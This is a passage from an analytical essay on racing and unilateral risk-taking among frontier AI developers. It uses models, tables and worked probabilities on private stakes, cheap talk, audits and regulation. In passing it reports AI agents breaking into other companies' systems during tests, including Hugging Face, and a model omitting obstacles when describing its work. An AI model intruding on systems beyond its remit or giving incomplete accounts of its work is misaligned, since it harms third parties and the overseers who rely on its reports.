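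For the same reason, the careful developer's influence on its rivals can matter more than the safety of its own system. Suppose four developers each have a 5% risk, and a fifth with a 1% risk considers joining them. Its own system would raise the total risk from 18.5% to 19.4%. It could offset that increase by reducing each rival's risk from 5% to about 4.8%. If its own risk were also 5%, it would have to reduce each rival's risk to about 3.8%.

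Amodei believes Anthropic has this kind of influence, which he calls a race to the top. Thezvi quotes him as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. He also objects that a company racing to build superintelligence leads others to race too, and that it could set a good example from second place.

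In the example above, if the careful newcomer's presence made the other four hurry enough to raise their risks from 5% to 6%, the total risk would rise to 23% instead of 19.4%. To justify its place at the frontier, a company therefore needs evidence that it makes its rivals more careful, or at least doesn't make them hurry, and its own safety record isn't enough to show this.

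## Unequal private stakes and the threshold for proceeding

A company earns money by staying at the frontier, even if it says it must stay there for everyone's sake. This makes no difference in the simple model, where the threshold for proceeding is zero whatever a developer stands to gain. A real developer may also consider its private stake, meaning what it gains or loses by proceeding, apart from the effect on the common good.

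### What a private gain does to the decision

Let s be the private stake, in the same units as V\*, and let w be the weight the developer gives to the common good compared with its own gain. It proceeds if

w × estimate + s > 0

so its threshold is −s/w. A large gain lowers the threshold, and so does a lack of concern for other people. With s = 1 and w = 1 the threshold is −1, but a developer with a gain of only 0.2 reaches the same threshold if w is also 0.2.

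Take the usual harmful step, with V\* = −1 and σ = 1. A disinterested developer proceeds 16% of the time and a developer with a threshold of −1 proceeds 50% of the time. Four disinterested developers together also have a 50% chance of producing at least one mistaken "yes", so the one with the private stake counts as four ordinary developers. The table shows what this does to a group of five with independent errors. (These and the other calculated figures below are illustrations, except where they come from a named source.)

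| Thresholds of the five developers | Harmful step taken (V\* = −1) | Beneficial step missed (V\* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 58% | 0.01% |
| Four at 0, one at −1 | 75% | 0.001% |
| All at −1 | 97% | Almost never |
| All at +1 | 11% | 3% |
| Four at +1, one at −1 | 54% | 0.1% |

Caution by four developers can't make up for the fifth's greater willingness to proceed. If the four raise their thresholds from 0 to +1, the risk that at least one developer takes the step falls only from 75% to 54%, because the fifth would take it half the time even if it had no rivals.

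The private stake matters more when the step is more harmful. If the step's true value, V\*, is −2, a developer with a threshold of −1 is as dangerous as 7.5 disinterested ones. A disinterested developer proceeds only if it overestimates the value by more than 2, which rarely happens, while the developer with the stake proceeds if it overestimates by more than 1.

Bostrom and colleagues are still right that the curse is "not caused by self-interest", but motives also matter, even though people sometimes cite the claim as if they didn't. In the second row, 17 of the 75 percentage points come entirely from one company's private stake, and those 17 points need a different remedy from the rest.

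Better evidence reduces the curse but may not reduce the effect of a private stake. At V\* = −1, a developer with a threshold of −1 proceeds half the time however accurate its tests are. If the step is less harmful, with V\* = −0.5, better tests make this developer more likely to proceed. Halving σ raises its chance of proceeding from 69% to 84%, because it can be more confident that the harm is smaller than its gain. The same change lowers a disinterested developer's chance from 31% to 16%.

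Sharing evidence has the same limitation. If all five developers pool their estimates but each can still act alone, the one with the lowest threshold decides for everyone, and the step goes ahead 50% of the time. If they vote on the pooled estimate and accept the result, the four disinterested developers outvote the fifth, and the step goes ahead 1.3% of the time. So when stakes differ, developers need to decide jointly as well as share evidence.

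### Where the stakes differ

Investors pay for expected growth, so a release can add far more to a company's value than to its revenue. If they value a company at twenty times its annual revenue, a model that brings in another $1 billion a year adds about $20 billion to its value. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta publish audited accounts, but the revenue figures that circulate for privately held developers are usually run rates. A run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and typically no auditor has checked it.

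A company that plans to list its shares in the spring gains more from a release in February than from the same release in June, so its threshold for proceeding may fall for a few months and then recover. Employees who hold shares face the same incentive.

Companies that sell little besides AI depend on each model more than diversified ones do. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could survive a long delay. A company without such income might run out of money, and one that expects to fail anyway has little to lose by taking a big risk, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Diversification doesn't always make a company patient, though, because AI may threaten its existing business. Google has reason to hurry if people start asking chatbots instead of searching the web.

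State backing can make a developer more or less willing to proceed. A government that covers a developer's losses reduces the pressure to earn revenue, but also the fear of failure. What the government wants in return depends on how it expects other countries to respond. In comments from May 2025 on the essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, Carl Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down without an international agreement, its lead would shrink and it would have less room to pause when a pause mattered most. Another commenter replied that the rival country might pause too. A government that agrees with Shulman will reward its developers for speed.

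Private stakes can be professional as well as financial. Armstrong says the scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous fought to defend their field, which he considers natural and even obligatory given how hard researchers compete. The head of a training team whose career depends on the next model is in a similar position, and may lower the company's threshold even if its owners would prefer to wait.

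### What holds a company back

Some private stakes raise the threshold for proceeding, and legal liability does so most directly. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have to count that harm as its own cost, but a company can't pay more than it has.

Suppose a step would earn a company $1 billion and has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the step is clearly bad. A company with $100 billion in assets expects to pay $2 billion in compensation, twice what it would gain, so it holds back. A company with $20 billion expects to pay only $0.4 billion, so it goes ahead. Doubling the possible damage would change neither company's calculation, because both would already lose everything.

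Liability therefore restrains a company least when the possible harm is largest compared with its assets. A company as small as Z.ai could pay for only a tiny part of a disaster costing billions. Its shareholders also can't lose more than they invested. Compulsory insurance would help because the company would pay a premium before anything went wrong. But an insurer's assets are limited too, and the worst disasters might leave no court to order compensation.

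Reputation restrains a company only if customers can tell who was at fault and have a better alternative. When the tests built by Irregular led to intrusions by models from four leading companies, a customer who wanted to punish one company had few other frontier developers to choose from that hadn't had the same problem. People's dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome also weakens when several companies share the blame.

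The remaining restraint is the company's own exposure to disaster. Matthew Barnett, in another comment on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, points out that a catastrophe would wipe out developers' billions of dollars in equity and that their founders and employees would be among the victims. He concludes that companies appear to race because they disagree about the risks and benefits, rather than because each gains by defecting while the others hold back. If he is right, private stakes matter little, and the simple model fits better than its critics think.

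However, a company that would itself suffer in a disaster may still ignore the harm to everyone else. Suppose a release raises a company's value by 1% and the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The owners' expected financial gain is ten times their expected financial loss, whatever the company is worth. The same release would kill about eight million people in expectation. The owners would also be risking their own lives, but many people accept a small extra risk of death for a large reward.

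Barnett supports his argument with a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a single planner weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction and chooses the best pace. The planner counts everybody's losses, so the model can't show what several companies would do when each counts mainly its own.

### A prize for arriving first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how far competing companies' incentives depart from their joint interest. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies each choose what share of their compute to use to make models more capable. A disaster at any of them destroys the value of all three.

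Each company goes faster than would be best for the three together, because it counts only its own loss from the danger its speed adds and because it could win a commercial prize worth as much as the rest of the three companies' combined value. A company a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

Gan asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepted it. Under a rule that binds all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, which covers the cost of receiving the profits later. A racing company would need a reduction of 8.3 points. Of that, 0.25 points again cover that cost, 0.5 come from ignoring the others' losses and about 7.5 come from the prize.

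When the companies race, they finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one company slows to the common rule's speed, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

The share of the gap due to the prize depends on which incentive Gan removes first. Removing the prize first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes each company count the full danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the incentives multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger will race three times as hard for any given prize.

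| Prize's share of the gap | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

These figures are much less certain than they look. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and takes the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He then sets the strength of the competition so that the companies choose to race at that speed. The model therefore can't predict how fast companies will race or establish that a prize drives them. No strength of competition would reproduce the assumed speed if the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months or the racing risk were below about 12%.

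Because the three companies are identical, we can also learn little from the model about a company with an unusually large stake. The size of the stake does matter in the model. When Gan reduces the prize from half of the total value at stake to a quarter, the share of compute spent on capability research falls from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. No company in the model misjudges the danger, so any errors in the companies' estimates would add to the risk he calculates.

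Gan's common rule isn't the best outcome for society either, since he leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the three companies and the benefits customers get from better AI. He also expects little from the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so each would still gain as much by going faster. In his calculations, companies that have to spend more on safety research race harder, which undoes part of the improvement.

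### An experiment on falling behind

A company's position in the race could also affect its threshold. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs. Each player took the role of a technology company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

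The winner could also suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Under these rules, two players who always chose safety would expect to earn about 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 61 points each in the 10% treatment, 27 in the 60% treatment and 7 in the 90% treatment.

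Players still chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that players would choose safe development more often at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. A separate test of willingness to take risks didn't predict who would choose unsafe development.

The opponent's last move best predicted whether a player would choose unsafe development. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made one. There is weaker evidence for the effect in the title, that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They did so only in some circumstances, mainly when both players had just played safe, and the effect was statistically significant only in the fullest version of the analysis (p = 0.048).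 In the simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, though that could be chance. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they acknowledge that the patterns don't establish what caused the players' choices.

The experiment shows that people can keep racing even when they know the odds and both would be much better off playing safe. It can't show how a company behaves when it falls behind, because the players were strangers competing for a few pounds, without boards, regulators or customers. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI company's decision puts other people at risk. For companies, the finding about copying a rival's last move is probably more useful than the one about falling behind, because it was much stronger and appeared in every version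 of the analysis.

### Telling motive from belief

A developer with a threshold of −1 and unbiased estimates behaves exactly like one with a threshold of zero that overestimates the value of every step by 1. Both take a step with V\* = −1 half the time, and they are equally likely to take a step at every other value of V\*. We therefore can't tell which kind of developer a company is from a record of the steps it took, no matter how long the record is.

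A company may take a harmful step because it underestimates the harm or because it stands to gain privately. We can predict whether it will proceed without knowing which cause applies, but we need to know in order to change its behaviour. Better evidence can correct a company that is too optimistic, but one that already knows the step is harmful will stop only if someone changes its payoff or takes the decision away from it. The two causes can also combine, because people find it easier to believe that a profitable step is safe.

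Telling them apart requires a situation in which the stakes change and the evidence doesn't, or the reverse.

| Test | If optimism is the cause | If private stakes are the cause | What could mislead us |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share listing gets a date, with no new safety evidence | The company's standard for release stays the same | It releases more readily as the date approaches | It may have learned something in private |
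| Evidence of harm becomes strong enough to convince outsiders | It stops | It continues if its gain still outweighs the harm it counts | An optimist may dispute the evidence |
| Every competitor would accept the same limit | It opposes limits on steps it thinks are good | It may welcome a limit that also binds its rivals | A leader may want to preserve its lead |
| Employees see the same evidence but own different amounts of stock | Their views don't depend on their shares | Those with the most to gain are the most favourable | Optimists may choose to keep their shares |

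Anthropic's recent decision to drop its commitment to pause shows how hard the tests are to apply. It cited its rivals' behaviour, not new evidence that training was safe, which looks like a response to private stakes. But a pause does less good when others carry on, so even a selfless developer might have dropped the commitment.

Amodei and Altman's support for pacing the whole industry is some evidence against pure optimism, since someone who thought the current speed was best would have little reason to want a common limit. The same support would be stronger evidence if it came from companies that were behind, because the leaders have the most to gain from a limit that keeps every company in its current position.

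The first test is probably the cleanest, but it needs many decisions. If an approaching listing lowered a company's threshold from 0 to −1, its chance of taking a step with V\* = −1 would rise from 16% to 50%. An ordinary statistical test would need about 29 comparable decisions before the change and 29 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a shift. A developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, so researchers would have to use smaller, more frequent ones, such as whether to delay a minor update after a bad test result. Companies rarely publish those smaller decisions.

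## What developers' stated risk estimates can be used for

A developer may say publicly how dangerous it thinks its latest model is. If these statements were honest, developers could correct for much of the curse by averaging one another's estimates, or by asking whether anyone else who has seen the evidence favours going ahead. But this requires knowing what the others really think, and a rival with a private stake may have reason to report an estimate it doesn't believe.

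### One false report among five

Suppose five developers with independent errors (σ = 1) decide together about a step with V\* = −1. If they all report honestly and act on the average, they take the step 1.3% of the time. If one of them adds 2.5 to its estimate to get the step approved, the average rises by 0.5 and the error rate rises to 13%. The table compares averaging with voting. (Except where a named source supplies them, the calculated figures below are illustrations.)

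| Decision rule | All five honest | One developer pushes for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the reports, one inflated by 2.5 | 1.3% | 13% |
| Average of the reports, one inflated by 5 | 1.3% | 50% |
| Majority vote, one always voting yes | 3% | 12% |
| Four votes out of five needed, one always voting yes | 0.3% | 1.4% |

A larger lie moves the average further, but it still counts as only one vote. The developers can get the same protection while still using numerical estimates if they decide by the median. The median of five estimates is above zero exactly when at least three of them are, so it gives the same result as a majority vote.

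Voting stops working when false reports are common. If two of five developers always vote yes, a simple majority approves the harmful step 40% of the time, and if three do, it is always approved. Requiring four votes is safer, but five honest developers would then reject a good step (V\* = +1) 18% of the time, compared with 3% under a simple majority.

If everyone knew that the fifth developer always added 2.5 to its estimate, they could subtract it and lose no information. Usually they can only guess the amount. Suppose the inflation averages 2.5 but varies with a standard deviation of 2. If the group subtracts 2.5 and gives all five reports equal weight, it takes the harmful step 4.8% of the time. Ignoring the fifth developer's report lowers this to 2.3%, and giving it the ideal small weight instead lowers it only to 2.0%. A report that may be slanted by an unknown amount therefore adds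 very little, even if the developer's underlying estimate is good.

### What costless words can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed how much an informed party will tell a decision-maker when the two want different decisions and the informed party can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. In equilibrium, the informed party reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Its statements convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

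Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple case in *Lecture 4* that we can apply to a model release. A developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. A regulator wants to grant a level of access that matches the model's safety, while the developer wants a level that is higher by b. If the regulator believed the exact numbers the developer reported, the developer would add b to the true number, so the regulator can't believe them.

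A developer can credibly report a range even when it can't credibly report an exact number. Suppose the regulator responds to each range by granting the level at its midpoint. A developer whose model lies on the border between two ranges must find both responses equally good, or it would misreport. Since its preferred level is b above the border, the upper range has to be 4b longer than the lower one. Because each range must be longer than the one below it, only a few fit between 0 and 1. The developer can credibly distinguish seven levels of safety at b = 0.01, three at 0.05, and only two at 0.1. When b is 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from the developer's statements.

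The unequal lengths make bad news more precise than good news. At b = 0.1 the two credible statements are "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", so the reassuring statement leaves a range more than twice as wide as the worrying one. Admissions therefore deserve more weight than reassurances. For example, OpenAI reported in its documentation that GPT-6.2 Astra left out obstacles more often when describing its work, and the company gained nothing obvious from saying so.

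Wolitzky also notes that if a speaker wants approval whatever the facts are, cheap talk about a yes-or-no decision is worthless. Comparisons can be more informative. In his example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants to sell either one, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer's answer to "which of these two safeguards is weaker?" may be more useful than its answer to "is the model safe?" Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, though, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could distort the seller's answer.

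Conditional promises are also often weak evidence of what a developer intends. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so", and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that. Both may have meant it, but nobody had met the condition, so someone who intended to race could have given the same answer without giving anything up.

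### Reasons to understate and to overstate

A developer has several reasons to understate the risks of its products. Customers avoid products they think are dangerous, investors worry about liability, and regulators may block a release. Internal documents released in American lawsuits showed that tobacco companies, for example, had publicly denied the dangers of smoking long after their own scientists accepted them.

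The record for AI is much thinner. Nobody seems to have published documents showing that a frontier developer's private estimate of a release's risk differed from its public one. The nearest thing is an allegation by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, who said in 2024 that Sam Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's chairman replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety were not behind the board's decision to dismiss Altman. An internal email does show that a public stance can serve a private purpose. In 2016 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing all its science was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", though it would make sense to become less open later. OpenAI published the email during its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

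Developers can also benefit from overstating risk, because a dangerous model must also be a powerful one. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse, and critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It could have acted this way whether it was exaggerating the risk or being honestly cautious.

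Alarm may also lead to rules that burden a company's rivals. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat". The FTC is also investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, which could eventually make it possible to compare what the companies said with what they believed.

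The two motives do not necessarily cancel out. A company can gain from exaggerating the danger of AI in general while playing down the danger of its own next release. Its risk estimate would then be too low for that release and too high for a rival's. Self-favouring bias produces the same pattern without any dishonesty.

### Reading a system card

Most stated estimates appear in system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. A card typically covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and ends with a risk level or a decision about safeguards. It rarely gives anything like V\*, which would require estimating the probability and size of the harm, as well as the benefits.

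Verbal risk levels are hard to turn into numbers. In the 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by the "serious possibility" of an invasion in a report they had all approved, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. A "low" risk of catastrophe could vary by a much larger factor, since one chance in a hundred and one in a million both sound low.

The levels also change. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "low" in three of its four risk categories and "medium" in persuasion. The following year it revised its framework, dropped both of those levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a category. Comparing OpenAI's ratings over time therefore requires the underlying test results. A company that sets its own thresholds can also move one that a model is about to cross. It may have a good reason, such as better evidence about what attackers need, but outsiders can't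 tell from the revision alone.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not established this. "Cannot rule out" mainly describes σ, the spread of the developer's error, because the tests could no longer tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A developer that tests thoroughly may reach that point sooner than one that runs a few easy tests and declares the danger absent, so ranking developers by these phrases could put the most careful one last.

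Coarse ratings wouldn't be a serious problem if everyone used the same scale. In the table above, reducing five honest estimates to yes or no raises the error rate only from 1.3% to 3%, and it limits how much one exaggerated estimate can change the result. But if each developer sets its own threshold for yes, the votes mean different things and can't sensibly be added up.

### News that arrives late

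Even an honest estimate can be out of date, because a developer may learn about harm its systems caused later than the victim does. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic's delay was much longer, as it learned of its January incident only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Even a completely honest estimate from Anthropic in the first half of the year would have left the incident out. Other developers that planned similar tests also went without the warning.

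Companies sometimes delay disclosing what they know about a risk. The test results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra reached the public through a newspaper report. Secrecy was easier to justify for the cryptographic discoveries of late 2026, since the details could help attackers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and AI companies reiterated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders have to trust this assessment, because publishing the evidence they would need to check it would be dangerous.

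### Making a report checkable

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as opposite ends of a continuum. Under verifiable disclosure, people can withhold information but can't lie. Between the two ends, lying is possible but carries some penalty.

When listeners can verify what a company publishes, its silence can become informative. A company with excellent test results will publish them, so listeners expect worse results from companies that don't. The best of those companies then gains from publishing too, and this continues until only those with the worst results stay silent. This reasoning fails if listeners don't know whether the results exist. When Z.ai published no safety tests for GLM-5.2, for instance, it might have had bad results or none at all. If developers publicly listed the tests they plan to run, later silence would be much easier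 to interpret.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers more reason to state risks accurately. It forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the definition of such an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so an agent that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours.

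In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. Those that sign the EU's code of practice send detailed reports to its AI Office, which can ask for more. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

The US federal measures are voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine frontier models before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the examination, and the signed version allows 30. The White House accord followed in September and fits on one page, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. It asks each of six companies for internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee that reviews the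 results.

| Source of information | What it reveals, and to whom | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results and the developer's conclusions, to everyone | Tests the developer left out, and disagreement among its staff |
| Federal review before release | The model's capabilities, to government testers | Models the developer uses only internally |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work, to the company's board | The audit report |
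| California's law | The safety framework to everyone, and serious incidents to the state | Lesser incidents, and details the company removes as trade secrets |
| EU rules and code of practice | Risk assessments and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Most of the detail, from rivals and the public |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models and records, to the evaluators | Whatever their agreement stops them from publishing |

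Most of these arrangements inform an authority or a board rather than other developers. They can improve a regulator's decision, but a rival that wants to correct its own estimate learns little from them. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

CNA reports that, under the accord, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before the minimum standards for their controls are due. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work for firms that sell such audits, so they would benefit from strict rules, but the problem they describe is familiar. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the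 agencies that rated their mortgage securities. In a message that later became public, one analyst joked that his agency would rate a deal even if cows had structured it.

Letting a company choose its auditor can recreate the curse inside that company. An honest auditor with σ = 1 wrongly clears a step 16% of the time when V\* = −1. If the company privately consults three such auditors and hires the most favourable one, the step is cleared 40% of the time, the same as if three developers could each act alone. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor, or by making companies disclose every auditor they approached.

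Good audits would remove only part of the danger, because the companies in Gan's model race harder when they spend more on safety. If all three companies raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If a common limit on capability research also applied, it would fall to 4%.

### When knowing more about rivals makes things worse

An evaluator working inside a company sees how capable its unreleased models are. It is much less clear whether rivals should learn this too than whether they should learn about its risks.

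In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In the earlier example, with the hazard held constant at 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40, and breaking the agreement is worth only 0.345 if the rival notices at once. The value of breaking it rises with the lag between developing a capability and deploying it. It exceeds the value of pacing once the firm can hide for about 0.6 of the model's time units, which is long enough to build a lead that cuts the rival's profits by about a quarter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR.

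*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, models two firms that can't restart once they stop. Each is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, greater transparency can therefore first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and restore it only when detection becomes fast enough.

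Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report they published in a journal in 2016, found that information can be harmful in itself. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which slows it down by the same amount. The fastest team wins, and the chance that it avoids a disaster equals its safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for five teams:

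| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters most (μ = 5), high enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| Cutting corners matters more (μ = 1), high enmity (e = 1) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Cutting corners matters more (μ = 1), low enmity (e = 0.2) | 0% | 54% | 39% |

When capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes more risk when its closest rival is near. Total ignorance of capabilities is safest in all three rows, but real developers know a good deal about their own capabilities, so the last two columns matter more. In those columns, making capabilities public increases risk in the first row and reduces it in the last.

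In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states and let the weaker one sometimes win. Public information then has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless even a small lead nearly guarantees a win, so public information is usually safer than private. To illustrate the harm ignorance can do, they quote Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

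The disagreement comes largely from timing. In the two models of safety levels, each competitor chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so information also lets one firm reward another's restraint. Frontier developers revise their plans many times a year, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better, but the last weeks before a major release may be closer to the models with a single choice. Gan describes a more radical kind of openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. Nobody could then get ahead, and in his model they would all slow to the pace of a common rule. He adds that real publications come late and incomplete, and also reach foreign rivals.

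None of these results is an argument against sharing risk estimates. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams already know exactly how each safety level changes the chance of disaster, so they have nothing to learn from one another about V\*. In the unilateralist's curse, nobody knows V\*, so each developer's evidence is useful to the others. News that a rival is two months behind may tempt a developer to hurry, but it has a reason to wait if it learns that the rival's tests found a flaw in a safeguard they both use.

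An evaluator with access to several companies could tell them about a flaw without revealing who is ahead. It could also collect their risk estimates in confidence and publish only the median, but if all the companies relied on the evaluator's tests, their estimates would share its errors. Sharing information about risk without revealing capabilities is hardest for a discovery such as a new method of attack, because the evidence that a model is dangerous also shows what it can do.

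## A worked estimate for five developers

This example combines the departures from the simple model. Five developers, A to E, could each release a model with the same dangerous capability. One release is enough to cause the full harm, so V\* = −1 whether one developer releases or all five do. All the inputs are invented, and every result not credited to a source is calculated from them.

Developers A and B judge the step well (σ = 0.5), C and D have ordinary judgment (σ = 1), and E is badly informed (σ = 2). B, D and E would gain privately from a release, which lowers their thresholds to −0.5, while A and C have thresholds of zero. All five also rely on the same safety test. One time in five, the test misses the danger and raises every estimate by 1. The rest of the time, it slightly overstates the danger and lowers every estimate by 0.25. These shared errors average zero and are added to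 each developer's private error, which is all that σ measures here.

### Adding the departures one at a time

| Stage | Chance that at least one developer takes the step | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model (σ = 1, thresholds at zero, independent errors) | 58% | |
| With the shared error | 54% | −4.2 |
| With unequal accuracy as well | 53% | −0.6 |
| With private stakes as well | 67% | +13.8 |

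The shared error lowers the risk slightly even though it adds to the total error. In one case out of five, the test misses the danger and the chance of a release rises to 97%, but in the other four it falls to 43%.

Unequal accuracy then changes almost nothing. When the test misses the danger, the developers' estimates of the step's value center on zero, so each developer proceeds half the time whatever its σ. When the test is too harsh, E's extra mistakes nearly offset those A and B avoid.

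To repeat the last row, start with the probability that a developer holds back:

Φ((threshold − V\* − shared error) / σ)

For D, when the test is too harsh, this is Φ((−0.5 + 1 + 0.25) / 1) = Φ(0.75), or 77.3%.

| Developer | σ | Threshold | Holds back if the shared error is +1 | Holds back if the shared error is −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Φ(0) = 50.0% | Φ(2.5) = 99.4% |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | Φ(−1) = 15.9% | Φ(1.5) = 93.3% |
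| C | 1 | 0 | Φ(0) = 50.0% | Φ(1.25) = 89.4% |
| D | 1 | −0.5 | Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% | Φ(0.75) = 77.3% |
| E | 2 | −0.5 | Φ(−0.25) = 40.1% | Φ(0.375) = 64.6% |
| All five (the product) | | | 0.5% | 41.4% |

Weighting the two products by how often each shared error occurs gives the result:

P = 1 − (0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.414) = 67%

### Changing the case

If E couldn't release a model, the chance of a release would fall from 67% to 48%. Greater care by A and B, the two best-informed developers, would reduce it much less. In only about 4% of cases does A or B release a model while C, D and E all hold back, so the chance would still be 63% even if A and B never released anything.

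Removing the shared error raises the chance of a release to 71% if each developer decides alone, but it makes a mistaken release less likely if they decide together. Suppose they report their estimates honestly and release only if the average is above zero. They then release by mistake 11% of the time with the shared error and 2.5% of the time without it. Giving the better-informed developers more weight hardly helps, because nearly all of the 11% comes from cases in which the flawed test they share misses the danger. In those cases, the average is as likely to be above zero as below it.

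*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measured a similar loss among three AI models, each right about 82% of the time. Their majority vote was right 83% of the time, but would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent.

The thresholds could also be too low. Lewis and colleagues observed a reluctance to act alone. If that reluctance raised all five thresholds by 0.5, the chance would fall to 48%, the same as without E.

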